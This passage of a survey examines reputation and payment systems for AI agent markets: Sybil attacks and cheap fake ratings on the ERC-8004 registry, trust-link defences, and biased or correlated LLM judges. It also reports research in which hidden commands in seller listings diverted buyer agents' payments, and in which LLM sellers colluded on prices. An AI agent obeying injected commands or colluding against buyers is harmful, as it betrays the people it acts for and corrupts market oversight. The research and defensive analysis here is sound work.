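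At any moment, honest agents can lose at most the total capacity of the links from the honest group to the dishonest group. Unlike the limit from plain maximum flow, this one covers all of an attacker's identities together, because trust reserved for one payment can't support another at the same time.

A few trusted accounts supply the first links. A new provider can buy a link from one of them by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. The fee for $100 of trust is therefore $100, and splitting it among 50 fake identities buys no more trust in total.

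Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 fake identities to their test networks. Possible losses stayed at the limit, whereas under a score that counts good reviews, losses grew in proportion to the number of fakes. This result follows from the design, since the test kept the links from honest agents fixed, while real attackers would try to get more of those links.

The protection may block many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. In 44 cases, the links couldn't carry the money by any route. When each payment could use only one path of at most two links, 13 went through. Allowing up to eight paths of at most ten links each raised this to 50. In a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, these looser limits let every payment through. AgentValve might therefore work well in a mature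 market but make it hard for a young one to grow.

Approving a payment over a single direct link is also expensive for small jobs. It costs $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees, which is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment of one cent.

Dishonest buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by paying for good work and then leaving bad feedback. An operator might do this to cut off its rivals. Longer routes make the attack more powerful. With routes of up to 16 links, each dollar paid to honest agents can destroy up to $15 of trust. In the Ethereum network, the average was about $3 of trust destroyed per dollar paid.

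AgentValve limits losses at any one moment, but not their total over time. If clients can't spot bad work before the deadline, as with a contract in a language they don't read, the system frees the reserved trust and the same agent can use it again. Satisfied clients also keep adding to an agent's trust, so AgentValve doesn't remove the temptation to exploit a good reputation. An agent that does ten honest $100 jobs for one client gains $1,000 of direct trust, which it could later use for a single large fraud.

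### Which agents gain from these defences

An operator that can't profit from cheap fakes may still pay for a higher ranking. Taking first place with the largest buyer in the Anduin test costs $291, more than twice what the average x402 provider took in over the 157 days. Small operators could rarely afford this, but a well-funded one could treat it as advertising. Selection would then favour a few rich gamers over many poor ones. In the two-type model, the extra expense lowers gamers' profit per job, but they still spread if the additional work brings in enough to make up for it.

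Something similar happens in auctions. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) proves that only one auction rule always awards the item, treats bidders alike, charges nothing to those who bid nothing, and gives nobody a reason to bid falsely or invent extra bidders. That rule is to sell to the highest bidder at the second-highest price. A lottery would give poorer bidders a chance, but it would also encourage fake entrants. The theorem doesn't cover reputation systems, though the 10% that EigenTrust reserves for newcomers is a kind of lottery and has the same weakness.

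Connections matter as much as money. Suppose two translation agents do equally good work, but one by chance finds its first clients among the customers of a popular weather service. Under Anduin, the weather service's other customers can then discover that agent, and each new client makes it visible to more buyers. The other agent remains unrated for all of them. Operators who understand this will offer discounts to well-connected clients. Selection can also spread skill at winning such clients, as a correlated trait, whether or not the agents that have it do better work.

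Trusted accounts have even more influence, since their choices decide where trust begins. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture that no reputation system can simultaneously resist Sybil attacks, do without trusted parties and cover every kind of contribution. Their proposal accepts some manipulation and tries to limit what attackers gain from it.

Established agents benefit because they already have links. A copy of a successful agent under a new name has no payment history, so Anduin can't rate it. This tends to concentrate work under a few old names, as high dues do.

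Selection would improve the work only if the agents that gain most from these defences were also the better ones. Neither the Anduin nor the AgentValve test measured the quality of providers' work. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, simulated a different defence, which scores each author by the weakest of several signals so that inflating one of them achieves nothing. Networks of fake identities lost rank once they grew beyond a small size. But rank also became less closely related to quality among honest authors, so selection by rank would favour the best of them less.

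## Measured manipulation in a public registry of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a public standard for recording AI agents' identities and their clients' feedback. Anyone can read its records, and almost anyone can add to them. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a fake rating cost between a quarter of a cent and about five cents, and that most reviewers' accounts shared a funding source with other reviewers' accounts. They did not measure whether fake ratings win an agent any work.

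### Who may rate an agent

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the *ERC-8004* standard in August 2025, and it went live on Ethereum the following January. It has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token that can point to a file describing the agent and how to reach it. The Reputation Registry stores feedback. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as repeating the job, but Xiong and colleagues found no live version of it on the blockchains they studied.

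The rules on feedback became looser before the launch. In the first draft, every participant had to register, and by accepting a task, an agent authorised the client to rate it. A later draft from Ethereum let unregistered clients leave feedback, scored from 0 to 100, but only with the agent's signed permission. That draft acknowledged that Sybil attacks would remain possible. An operator could give permission to its own fake clients and withhold it from real ones who seemed likely to complain.

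The version in use has neither rule. Any account can rate any agent, except that an agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it from their own accounts. A rating can be almost any positive or negative number up to 10³⁸ in size. According to HODL FM, this change lets reviewers record things like downvotes, uptime percentages and revenue. Reviewers can add two tags to show what the number measures, and a link to evidence such as a payment record.

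The registry gives agents no official score. To get a score, software submits a list of reviewers and a tag, and receives the average of those reviewers' ratings. The list can't be empty, a rule that Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the manual for a programming library, describes as a way to avoid Sybil attacks. But another function returns the list of everyone who has rated the agent, and a careless developer can submit that list.

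### Mostly empty registrations

Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations and 155,300 feedback records made up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a cheaper network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
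| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A declared service is only an entry in a file, so the share of agents that would answer a client may be even lower.

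The number of identities is a poor measure of an agent's success. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BSC. Only 4% of BSC's agents had a valid file and declared any service, so the number of registrations is weak evidence that this variant had taken over the market. Bulk registration can also be innocent. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

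Few agents have many reviewers. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted more than 34,000 agents on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that 95% had no clients on record and only 35 had more than four. Registered agents seldom rated one another.

The registry has kept growing. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records on 26 blockchains at the start of August, and Zhang and colleagues put the number of identities above 550,000 by October. These totals are approximate. The registry never deletes feedback, yet Jin and colleagues' source showed only 11,705 feedback records on BSC, fewer than half as many as Xiong and colleagues had collected there in May.

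### What the ratings measure

An average rating is only useful if the ratings in it measure the same thing on the same scale. On Base, 730 of the ratings above 100 were revenue figures. Filtering by tag doesn't always fix this. On Ethereum, some reviewers who used the tag "review" evidently scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100, so a perfect 5 and a good 90 would average 47.5.

It is also unclear how many reviewers were ever clients. Besides checking the feedback itself for evidence, Xiong and colleagues looked for payments on Base of the type that x402 uses. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had made such a payment to anyone during the study, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The rest may have used free services or paid another way, so their ratings aren't necessarily fake, but a buyer can't confirm that they come from customers.

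If ratings reflected quality, an agent with high ratings on one blockchain should tend to have high ratings on another. Xiong and colleagues checked this for agents that declared identities on more than one blockchain. The correlation was 0.05 among 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, and 0.14 among 28 rated on both Ethereum and Base. Neither differed significantly from zero. Reviewers on different blockchains may have been rating different things. If so, routing by one score would favour different agents than routing by the other, and at least one of the scores would be a poor guide to overall quality.

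### The price of a high score

Suppose a purchasing agent hires only agents with an average rating of at least 90 out of 100. An agent has n ratings with an average of m, and its operator adds k fake ratings of 100. The new average is (n × m + 100 × k) ÷ (n + k). Setting this equal to the target and solving for k gives Xiong and colleagues' formula:

k = n × (target − m) ÷ (100 − target), rounded up.

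An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs 4 × 5 ÷ 10 = 2 fake ratings of 100 to reach 90. One with 1,000 ratings averaging 80 needs 1,000 fakes. The operator pays only the transaction fees, which would total $2.70 on Base. The cost of faking rises only in proportion to the number of honest ratings, and most agents have very few. The median agent needed just one fake rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer.

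A higher threshold takes more fake ratings to reach. The agent with four ratings averaging 85 would need eight fake ratings to reach 95. But a threshold of 95 would also exclude an honest agent that averages 92, and more than 60% of agents could still reach it with five fake ratings or fewer.

The formula assumes that the purchasing agent caps ratings at 100. If it accepts any number, one rating is always enough, whatever the agent's record. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. If ratings had to lie between 0 and 100, a rival would need 171 ratings of zero to push that agent below 90. Those ratings would cost 46 cents at the price on Base.

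These prices are far too low to make a high rating an honest signal. Jin and colleagues put the average x402 payment on Base at 5.5 cents, about 20 times the price of a fake rating there, so one extra job could pay for the fake. Xiong and colleagues found that, among agents on Base with payments they could identify, the median had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the price of a fake rating. That ratio exaggerates the gain from cheating, because an agent would have earned some of its income anyway. But a fake rating would pay for itself if it raised the median agent's income by only 0.4%, before the cost of doing the extra work.

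### Reviewers who share a source of money

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil attacks by tracing where reviewers' money came from, since a new blockchain account needs money for fees before it can submit a rating. They identified the account that first sent money to each reviewer, then the account that first funded that one, and so on. They combined these trails across the three blockchains and treated several reviewers as a possible campaign if their trails led back to the same account.

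A shared funder doesn't prove common control. Strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may receive it from the same exchange account. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but they don't mention excluding exchanges, which can pay customers from ordinary accounts. Following the trail through several funders makes accidental links more likely. A platform that gives its users starting money would also link them. When describing their method, Xiong and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns, which is more accurate than the claim in their abstract that these reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior".

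On Base, 770 feedback records included a claimed proof of payment, and the test flagged 713 of them. For 669 of the 770, Xiong and colleagues found the cited payment on the blockchain, and all but one of these payments went into the escrow account of the Virtuals market. At least 612 records were therefore both flagged and linked to a real payment. Some reviewers may have paid their own agents or copied the details of someone else's payment. Others may have been genuine Virtuals customers whose accounts shared a source of money.

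The reviewers' behaviour is better evidence of coordination. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the feedback on that blockchain. They wrote 6,295 of these within 24 hours, and 73% of their ratings were exactly 70. Unrelated customers of an exchange would be very unlikely to do this. On Ethereum, nine linked reviewers wrote 90 ratings of the same three agents, and 89% of these were 100, which looks like promotion.

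The funding test can also miss coordination because it leaves out accounts whose first funder was a smart contract. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them then made no further transactions. The test excludes these accounts, even though they are some of the clearest evidence of common control in the study. An operator could also escape the test by withdrawing money from several exchanges. The true share of reviewers under common control could therefore be higher or lower than the share Xiong and colleagues flagged.

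Coordinated ratings aren't always fraudulent. They can come from a service that checks whether agents are running, for example, rather than from customers. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined feedback on the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum. One automated account had written 645 of the 980 feedback records, covering 576 agents, almost all with tags for trust or for whether an agent was online. Liu doesn't judge whether the ratings were authentic.

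Something similar might explain part of the activity on Base, where many tags concern risk. Flagged reviewers there rated 11,618 agents that had no link to a registration file. Promoting an agent makes little sense if buyers can't find out what it does or how to reach it, whereas an automated risk-scoring service might well rate every agent in the registry. But such a service would have no obvious need for hundreds of accounts. Alternatively, operators may have been building up records for identities they planned to use or sell later.

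### Scores without the flagged ratings

Xiong and colleagues recalculated every agent's average without the flagged ratings. On BSC and Base, most rated agents had no ratings left. Ethereum was different because flagged reviewers had written only 41% of its feedback, compared with 96% on BSC and 93% on Base.

Among agents that still had some ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 points on BSC and 0.2 on Base. Flagged reviewers therefore inflated scores on Ethereum, but on BSC they were usually harsher than the other reviewers of the same agents. They may have been attacking rivals, but a group that gives nearly everyone 70 would also lower the score of any agent whose other reviewers were more generous.

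Deliberate promotion fits the Ethereum data best. Buyers would be most likely to hire agents with a valid file and a declared service. Among rated agents of this kind on Ethereum, 81% had received flagged ratings, and removing those ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points. In the earlier two-type model with a steepness of b = 10, an agent with a lead of 11 points out of 100 would get three times as many jobs. This assumes that buyers use this score, and the 11-point estimate comes from only 164 agents.

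### From manipulated ratings to selection

Xiong and colleagues didn't examine whether the agents with inflated scores got more work. The ratings would select for gaming only if buyers chose agents by these scores, the extra jobs were profitable, and operators copied the agents that earned the money. The study shows that manipulation is cheap and suggests that it is common. Selection for gaming could happen under these conditions, but the study doesn't show that it did. Buyers who distrust the registry may ignore its scores, and then the fake ratings wouldn't affect which agents spread.

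OB-David found that, after statistical adjustment, accounts more active on Ethereum tended to have better reputations. This could mean that ratings bring in work, but OB-David thinks it more likely that busy agents have more chances to receive feedback.

To study selection, researchers would have to track agents' earnings after their ratings changed. Xiong and colleagues' data show that this is hard even when every payment is public. Several agents may share one payment address. Virtuals pays its sellers from a common escrow account, and none of the addresses it paid matched a payment address declared in the registry. Researchers may therefore see an agent's rating rise but be unable to tell whether its income rose too. They would also need to know which prompts and tools operators copied, because the registry records new identities but not which agents they descend from.

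### Defences and proposed repairs

Supporters of ERC-8004 can fairly object that Xiong and colleagues tested an average that the standard warns against. The standard's designers left reviewers and tags open so that different services could use the data in different ways. They expected buyers to choose which reviewers to trust, and outside services to rate the reviewers and calculate more reliable scores. Xiong and colleagues accept that the openness was intentional, but say the expected system for rating reviewers doesn't exist yet.

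Some services calculate scores from the registry. QuickNode (2026) describes an explorer that averages the ratings under each tag, leaving out any that reviewers have withdrawn. To discourage manipulation, it also gives agents a lower reliability score if reviewers often withdraw their feedback. It seems that a rival could exploit this to lower an agent's score by posting ratings and then withdrawing them.

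Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry hide identities that lack a working registration file and fix the unit and range for each tag. They also recommend replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean and limiting each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median resists extreme values, but it gives little protection to agents with few ratings. If an agent has four honest ratings, which is close to the average on Base, five fake ratings of 100, costing 1.4 cents in total, would make its median 100.

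Another recommendation is to require a verifiable payment or task behind every rating. An operator could still pay its own agent and lose only the transaction fee. At the average fee Ramji and colleagues found, a fake rating on Base would cost about 2 cents, seven times the current price but still less than the average x402 payment. Xiong and colleagues therefore also suggest giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more, or requiring a stake. Weighting by payments would deter operators only if they lost part of each payment, as they do on Virtuals, which deducts a fee before paying the seller.

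Xiong and colleagues would also treat accounts with the same funder or verified identity as a single reviewer, and extend the ban on rating one's own agent to accounts with the same funder as the owner. That would make simple Sybil attacks harder. But if exchanges counted as funders, thousands of honest customers could count as one reviewer, while a dishonest operator could count as several by using several exchanges. They didn't test any of these changes, and they leave the effects on new agents to future research.

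Cronian and Johnson (2026) have proposed an addition to the standard, *ERC-8126*, that would check a registered agent's code, web application and wallet, among other things. These checks might identify unsafe software but wouldn't show whether a review came from a real client. Xiong and colleagues' findings also helped prompt AgentValve, the payment system based on links of trust.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would combine an agent's ratings from several blockchains under one identity that its owner can't transfer. Penalties for misconduct would stay with that identity even if the operator unlinked the penalized account. To discourage operators from relying on a few good ratings, TAP halves the quality part of an agent's score when it has only one rating. This discount shrinks as the agent gets more ratings and disappears at 1,024. At the price Xiong and colleagues measured on Base, an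 operator could buy 1,024 ratings for $2.76.

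## Collusion and bias when AI agents choose and rate each other

A registry could remove every fake account and still produce misleading scores if the remaining buyers and raters are AI agents with the same biases. For example, a popular language model that always hires the first translator to reply may be choosing for thousands of buyers, while a person with the same habit affects only their own hiring. The model's bias can therefore affect which agents earn enough to be copied.

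### Buyers that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft in which language models act for both buyers and sellers. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent might look for a Mexican restaurant that serves a particular dish and has live music. It searches the listings, messages some businesses, receives offers and pays for one. The customer benefits only if the order meets every requirement, and benefits more if the price is low.

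When the search gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time in a test of this bias. In some cases, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never waited for a second offer. Even GPT-4.1, which was the least biased when hiring contractors, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

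When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Even with more results, most models contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results talk to more unsuitable businesses, then accept a poor offer because it arrives early.

Buyers like these would select for agents that reply quickly. In the earlier two-type model, a tenfold advantage from replying first adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the exponent. Suppose a careless agent doesn't game its rating, so it scores 0.60 against an honest agent's 0.90. At b = 10, the rating gap contributes −3.0 and the careless agent's double profit contributes 0.7. If the careless agent also replies first every time, the total is almost zero. With any larger advantage from speed, careless agents would spread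 even though every rating was honest. They might well be faster, for example if they make offers before checking that they can do the job.

This calculation goes beyond the experiment, which had no ratings and no copying of successful businesses. Buyers may also wait longer when ratings differ clearly, and the models date from 2025. A market could remove much of the advantage by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together. That should help with the leading models, whose choices barely depended on the order of businesses in search results. The small model Qwen3-4B, however, picked the third of three identical businesses 57% to 67% of the time.

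In the same market, the rewards for deceiving a buyer depended on the buyer's model. Some businesses put invented awards, fake reviews or hidden commands in their descriptions. These had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with GPT-4o and two smaller models, hidden commands often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. An operator therefore has reason to find out which model most buyers use and tailor its tricks to it.

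### Judges that prefer familiar work

Markets such as Virtuals also use language models to judge finished work. A judge may honestly prefer answers written by its own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured this bias by having eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. If the other seven judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is two places. Comparing rankings of the same answer keeps good writing from being mistaken for bias.

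All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.2 places, ranging from 0.3 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The bias was about the same when judges had no scoring criteria, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced it by only 8%. Hiding which agent did a job is therefore a weak safeguard. Answers twice as long also ranked about 1.3 places higher. Selection by such judges would favour wordiness, the opposite of what happened to the silent calculators when Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions, so it is not yet known whether the judges' preferences match good medicine.

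A judge's preference for its own answers can extend to answers from other models in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of openly available models, with no judge rating its own answers. Judges from an answer's own family gave it 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, which may partly explain the preference. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though this doesn't prove that predictability caused it. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the winner in 55% of comparisons.

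Other tests have found little or no family bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares judges' scores with people's scores for answers from three models and reports no significant preference among judges for their own families. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, also reports no strong pattern of family bias. The bias seems to depend on the judge and the task, so a market would have to measure it for its own jobs.

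A judge can also favour related models because it makes the same mistakes they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges that marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. Selection based on such a judge's ratings could help remove the worst agents but would hold back the best ones.

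A family bias can reinforce itself when agents rate one another. Suppose two equally good families of translation agents share a market, and each rater adds 0.067 to the score of any agent in its own family. If one family supplies 60% of both the agents and the raters, its average rating is 0.013 higher. At b = 10, its odds grow by 14% in the next round, and it then supplies even more of the raters, so the larger family takes over without doing better work. The 0.067 is a rough conversion from a 6.7-point difference in head-to-head support, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact figure.

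### How many independent opinions

Asking more raters helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose k raters have equally variable errors, and the correlation between any two raters' errors is φ. The variance of their average is the variance of one rater's error times [1 + (k − 1)φ] ÷ k. For independent raters, it would be the variance of one error divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

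effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ].

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

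| Correlation between errors | 9 raters are worth | 100 raters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9 | 100 |
| 0.391 (Kohli's panel) | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 (an illustrative figure for copies of one model) | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A buyer may therefore learn little more from a hundred reviews by agents built on one model than from a single review. Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02%. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time.

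Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. More sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. People's judgements were also correlated, but ten human raters were equivalent to four to six independent ones on these tasks.

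### Limiting groups that share a model

A reputation system can stop copies of one model from counting as independent sources. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of agents that answer the same question and combine their answers. It limits the total influence of each "clone group", meaning all the agents built on one model, and doesn't count clones as independent support when it measures how widely agents support an answer. If the system relied only on past records, three dishonest agents with excellent histories could outvote seven honest ones.

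The system also checks each new answer before giving weight to the agent's record. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, and another program looks for signs of manipulation. An agent that gives suspicious answers loses influence immediately and for some time afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them dishonest, against seven attacks. In three attacks, the dishonest agents coordinated by giving the same random wrong answer, searching for the most influential wrong answer, or giving different responses that supported the same false conclusion. In two others, they built up good records before attacking, either all together or a few at a time. In the last two, they made small changes to an honest answer, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus or altering a limit in a program.

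| Task | Best rival, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best rival, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Python programming | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Labelling emotions, exact match | 21.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 36.4% | 34.4% | 34.9% | 33.9% |

MiniRep was clearly better at mathematics, where it beat every rival system in 84 of 112 combinations of attack and group. The other results were mixed, with differences of about two points or less on 100 tasks per subject. The tests compared complete systems, so they don't show how much the limit on clone groups contributed.

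The limit also depends on knowing which model each agent uses. Zhang and colleagues think a managed registry could supply this information, but on an open registry operators can misstate it. A dishonest operator would gain influence by claiming that its ten copies run on ten different models. Even accurate labels would not reveal the correlations Kohli found between companies. MiniRep also needs several agents to do the same job, but a client who wants one contract translated usually hires only one.

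AgentReputation, a proposed framework for markets in software-engineering agents, would record how each agent's work was checked alongside its score. Buyers could then distinguish between two debugging agents that both scored 0.95, one after quick automated tests and the other after expert review. The framework would also keep separate records for different kinds of task and require stricter checks for riskier jobs. If a market merged all these results into one number, selection would favour agents that sought out the easiest checks. AgentReputation is still a design, and how to measure the strength of a check remains an open question.

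### Agreements, mutual praise and silent coordination

Agents distort ratings unintentionally through shared habits and deliberately through collusion. The simplest form of collusion is an explicit agreement. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* studies such agreements over prices.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models play companies buying and selling metal, with instructions to make as much profit as possible. Buyers submit bids, sellers submit asking prices, and a matched pair trades at the midpoint. If a buyer bids $94 and a seller asks $92, they trade at $93, but if sellers agree to ask $94, the price rises to $94. The experiments compare sellers that can message one another with sellers that can't. They also show that using different models for the sellers, rather than the same one, does not always make them less prone to collude.

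These experiments concern prices, and the agents did not rate one another. A seller that keeps to a price agreement gives up the extra sales it could win by undercutting the others, but an agent loses almost nothing by praising another unless the two compete for the same work. Agreements to exchange praise may therefore be easier to keep, particularly between agents that do different work, such as translation and coding, but the auctions did not test this.

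Agents can end up praising each other without an agreement if each learns to reward those that rate it well, as eBay's users did. Suppose five agents score one another's work. Three honest agents do work worth 0.8, and two colluders do work worth 0.5. The honest agents score everyone accurately, while the colluders give each other 1.0 and the honest agents 0.4. Each colluder then averages (1.0 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.625, which is higher than each honest agent's average of (2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4) ÷ 4 = 0.6, even though the colluders' work is worse.

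Giving respected raters more weight can make this worse. In *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), agents rate one another's solutions, and each rating is weighted in proportion to the exponential of the rater's own reputation. This helps if good workers are also honest raters, but in the example, the colluders' higher scores would raise their reputations and give their next ratings more weight. If reputations run from 0 to 1, the most respected rater has at most 2.7 times the weight of the least respected, which limits the damage.

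Agents can also coordinate without communicating or rewarding each other. Copies of one model that face the same payment rule are likely to reason about it similarly. If reporting "good" every time is the most profitable strategy, they may all find it independently, leaving no evidence of a conspiracy in their messages for a platform to find.

### Paying raters for honest reports

Peer prediction is meant to reward honest reports when nobody can check them directly. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a version in 2005. Jurca and Faltings (2007) explain in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* that this version pays each client an amount that depends on both its own report and another client's report about the same provider. A client's own experience helps predict what the other client will report.

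Suppose a translation agent is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful agent satisfies 80% of its clients and a careless one satisfies 20%. Two clients each report "good" or "bad", and each gets $1 if their reports match. After a good job, a client thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is careful, so the chance that the other client was also satisfied is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

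If the other client is honest, then after a good job, reporting "good" earns 68 cents on average and reporting "bad" earns 32 cents. After a bad job the figures are reversed, so honesty is an equilibrium.

But if both clients always report "good", their reports always match and each earns the full $1. Neither can gain by changing its report, because a "bad" report would earn nothing, so this is also an equilibrium, and it pays more than honesty. Jurca (2007), in *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems*, proves that in any scheme of this kind with two possible reports and one other report for comparison, always reporting "good" and always reporting "bad" are both equilibria, and at least one of them pays more than honesty.

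Selection among raters could favor either honest reporting or always reporting "good". Suppose raters are paired at random and paid when their reports match, and operators copy the raters that earn most. Two honest raters match 68% of the time, while a rater that always reports "good" matches an honest one half the time and another like itself every time. Honest raters therefore earn more and spread when they are common. But once more than about 26% of raters always report "good", those raters earn more and take over, even though the payments are meant to reward honest reports.

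Peer prediction also assumes that reports are correlated only through the quality of the work. Two raters built on the same model may agree because both give long answers higher ratings. The scheme would pay them for that agreement, and a rater that correctly marked down a long, bad translation would lose money.

The payments also have to be large enough to outweigh any reward for lying. In the example, honesty earns 36 cents more than lying for each $1 paid for a match. The market would have to pay nearly three cents per match to outweigh a one-cent bribe, but the median job on x402 costs only one cent.

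### Rewards that discourage collusion

Jurca looked for payments that would remove the profitable lies. One solution needs at least four raters and pays a rater whose report matches those of all but one of the others. In an example with four clients of a plumber, a "good" report earns 6.29 if exactly two of the other three reports are "good", and a "bad" report earns 12.37 if exactly two of the others are "bad". If all four agree, they earn nothing, and anyone who disagrees with the other three earns a tiny amount. Everyone reporting "good" is therefore no longer an equilibrium, because each client would earn slightly more by switching to "bad".

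The design works if colluders all follow the same rule. If they can take different roles, three clients could always report "good" while the fourth always reported "bad". The three would each earn 6.29 whatever the plumber did. The fourth would earn almost nothing, but its partners could pay it to take part. Jurca proves that when all raters can take different roles, no payment scheme makes honesty the only equilibrium. At best, a designer can make lying worse than honesty for at least one member of the group. That member may then refuse to collude if the others can't share their earnings.

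If enough raters are honest, a payment scheme can make honesty the best choice whatever the colluders report, but no scheme can do this when more than half of the raters collude. In Jurca's simulations, this protection added little to the total payments while fewer than a third of raters colluded, but its cost rose rapidly after that. Xiong and colleagues flagged more than half of the reviewers on each blockchain they studied. If those flags are right, colluders could already be too numerous for such a scheme to work on a registry like ERC-8004.

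An operator that controls many raters is harder to stop because it can share the money among them. In theory, a payment scheme needs only one honest report to make the operator tell the truth, but the payments can become very large. With six reports about the plumber, the largest payment is about 46 if one party controls three of them and 5,569 if it controls five. If all the raters collude and share their earnings, no payment scheme can work.

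These designs also need information that a new market may lack. The platform has to know how common good and bad providers are and how often each satisfies a client, and it needs several reports about the same provider. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) limits its collusion-resistant schemes to markets where only hidden quality matters. If an agent works carefully for some clients and carelessly for others, one client's experience is weak evidence of another's, and a client who complains honestly may not be paid for the report because no other client had reason to complain.

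When a provider's effort is hidden, Jurca and Faltings suggest first asking the provider whether the job went well. It can admit that the job went wrong and refund the client. If it claims success and the client disagrees, the complaint damages the provider's reputation and the client pays a small fine. A client that keeps complaining despite the fines shows that it will always report bad work, so the provider has reason to treat it well. This works only with repeat clients, and few x402 buyers return.

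## Ratings alone compared with money at stake

An operator can escape a bad rating by leaving or changing its name, but it can't recover a lost stake that way. Warrants, which put a stake behind a single claim, should therefore deter lying even by sellers that don't care about their ratings. In the main experiment with AI on both sides of the market, sellers lied less when they could offer warrants, although none of them seems to have lost a stake.

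### A market with hidden quality

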